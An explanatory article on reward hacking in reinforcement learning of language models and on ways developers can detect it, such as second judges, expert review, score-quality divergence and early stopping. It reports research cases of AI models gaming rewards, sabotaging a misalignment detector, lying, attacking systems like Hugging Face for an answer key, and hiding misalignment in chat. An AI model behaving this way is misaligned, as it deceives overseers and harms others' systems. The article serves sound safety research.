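The rubric study measured only the quality of responses to the kinds of question used in training and in HealthBench. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, mostly from Anthropic, examined whether learning to hack one reward changes a model's behaviour elsewhere in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model knowledge of reward-hacking strategies, through artificial documents or in the prompt, and then trained it in some of the coding environments that Anthropic uses for its production models.

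Models that learned to exploit these environments also behaved badly in unrelated tests, an effect called emergent misalignment. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes one case in which the model produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, probably to avoid detection. Further training on human preferences only partly solved the problem. The model then behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in programming tasks, which a developer who tested it only in chat would have missed.

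Strict instructions not to hack also made sabotage and lying more likely. One proposed remedy is to use "inoculation prompts", which present the exploits as allowed during training. A plausible explanation is that a model learns a general habit of breaking rules when it exploits an environment against instructions, but learns only the exploit when it has permission.

The experiment shows that this kind of generalisation can happen, but not how often ordinary training causes it, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to hack. Anthropic's models and training details are also private, so *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeats both versions of the experiment outside the company to test whether the result holds for other models and open-source training methods.

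Researchers have also studied Hacker-Opus, a model trained to reward hack. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a forum post about the project, reports that the model took part in the attacks in every simulation of recent incidents in which AI agents had attacked computer systems without permission. In one simulation, it attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face to get an answer key. A version of the model from before the reward-hacking training never made such attacks, which is good evidence that the training caused the behaviour in the simulations. The post calls reward hacking only a "plausible risk factor" for the real incidents.

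Standard tests of behaviour gave little sign that Hacker-Opus was misaligned. In an assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic similarly says that checks before release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe in its own models, and that it couldn't identify a single root cause. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a security exercise that can't be solved within the permitted limits.

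### When does a shortcut count as hacking?

To count such cases, evaluators have to decide what the instructions allowed. For example, a user might ask an agent to make all the tests pass, and the agent might delete a test that contradicts the program's documentation. This may be a sensible repair if the user wanted only working software, but it is cheating if the user meant the tests to stay unchanged. A reward function that counts passing tests gives the same score either way.

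The formal definitions don't settle this, because they assume the true reward is known, and an ambiguous instruction leaves it unclear. *Correlated Proxies* also requires the proxy to have been reasonable to begin with. If a developer trains on a score unrelated to the goal and gets a bad result, the score was badly chosen, and the result wouldn't count as reward hacking under that paper's definition.

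In the rubric study, Mahmoud and colleagues call the long responses reward hacking because quality fell while the score rose. A critic could reply that the policy did what the rubric rewarded. The distinction matters mostly for choosing a fix, since a better judge can't repair a rubric that gives errors so little weight.

Single criteria can be ambiguous too. Under the judges' instructions, when a criterion lists examples after "such as" or "including", a response needs to give only some of them. Someone who thinks the criterion requires all of them would count some legitimate passes as exploitation. Whether an implied claim should count is also debatable, and these cases made up about a third of the errors in the study.

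The work on inoculation prompts suggests that the label is more than a matter of taste, because the same exploit may have different effects on a model's wider behaviour depending on whether the instructions permitted it. Developers can reduce the ambiguity by writing down which shortcuts are acceptable before they read any responses. They can then count forbidden, permitted and unclear cases separately.

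### Keeping a second judge out of training

The most direct way to detect exploitation is to score the same responses with a judge that has no influence on training. If the training judge's scores rise while the second judge's stay flat, the policy is probably exploiting errors that only the training judge makes. Mahmoud and colleagues exposed the weak judge this way. Calling three leading models for every criterion is expensive, but a developer can do it on a few hundred prompts at intervals.

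A second judge misses errors it shares with the training judge, and language models share many errors. It also misses flaws in the rubric if both judges use the same one. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel's scores with the rubric rose along with the training scores, but its ratings without rubrics fell. At least one outside measure should therefore not use the rubric.

The second judge also loses its independence if developers use it too often. Choosing the best of 50 checkpoints by its score is a form of best-of-N sampling, which favours checkpoints that the judge overrates. A final evaluation needs another judge or human raters.

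### Reading the highest-scoring responses

Expert review can reveal problems that no judge was instructed to look for. Reviewers should concentrate on the highest-scoring responses, where ranking errors do the most damage, because a random sample is likely to miss rare exploits. If a share p of responses contains an exploit, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

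A sample of 100 responses has a 63% chance of containing an exploit that occurs in 1% of responses, but only a 1% chance of containing one that occurs in 0.01%. In the heavy-tailed example, sorting by score would put the exploit at the top.

Sorting by score helps less when many responses tie for the top score, because an exploit may be one of a thousand responses that all pass the same test. Reviewers also need a sample of low-scoring responses to find good answers that the reward function wrongly rejects. Experts can overlook a subtle false claim in a long, fluent answer. Even a careful reading of chat responses wouldn't have revealed the misbehaviour that Anthropic's model showed only in programming tasks.

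### Watching for score and quality to part

Plotting the training score next to a separate measure of quality shows when the two diverge. An overall average can hide quality criteria that move in opposite directions. In the rubric study, completeness improved while correctness and conciseness declined, so a developer who tracked completeness alone would have seen steady progress.

This method depends on the quality measure and can be slow to give a warning. With 300 test prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.9 points, so one checkpoint isn't enough to detect a 3-point decline reliably. Measuring more prompts or looking for a trend across checkpoints helps, but training continues in the meantime. If quality collapses suddenly, the gap may appear only after the model has already got worse. The gap also doesn't identify its cause, which may be a weak judge, an incomplete rubric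 or an inaccurate quality measure.

### Attacking the reward function before training

A developer can look for exploits before the policy learns them, starting by scoring empty, irrelevant and overconfident answers. An automated search can also change a response's tokens repeatedly to raise its score, as Kwa and colleagues did for 1,000 rounds. To test a rubric, the developer can write responses that meet half of a two-part criterion, imply a required claim without stating it, or stay on topic without giving the right fact. These tests are suggested by the failures that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

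Such tests need few resources and can stop a bad run before it starts, but passing them is weak evidence that a reward function can't be exploited. An automated search may find strings that no policy would write and miss fluent exploits that a policy can reach in small steps. The policy also changes during training and may produce kinds of response that the tester didn't anticipate. The tests are therefore worth repeating during the run, using the policy's own recent responses as starting points.

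### Stopping early

If quality rises and then falls, the developer can stop near the peak or return to an earlier checkpoint. The training score is a poor guide to when quality peaks. In all four main runs of the rubric study, the training score was highest at or next to the last checkpoint, although the panel's score had already begun to fall in the runs with the weak judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write responses, and then measure how likely it would be to write the same responses without seeing the rubric:

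$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big]$$

They average the logarithms over the tokens of each response. The result is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same response without the rubric as it would with it. In every run, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The timing of the peaks is better evidence than the correlations between the two measures, which were 0.91 to 0.97, because two curves that both rise for most of a run would correlate strongly anyway.

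The benefit was modest. In three medical runs with the weak judge and policies of different sizes, the checkpoint with the highest training score fell between 0.45% and 1.81% short of the panel's best score. The checkpoint chosen by the new signal fell at most 0.13% short.

The signal also inherits any flaws in the rubric. With the strong judge, the signal kept improving until the end of training, even though judges that weren't given the rubric preferred the original model. Stopping at the peak also doesn't remove exploits the policy has already learned. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel rejected 39% of newly credited criteria at the first measurement, long before quality on HealthBench began to fall.
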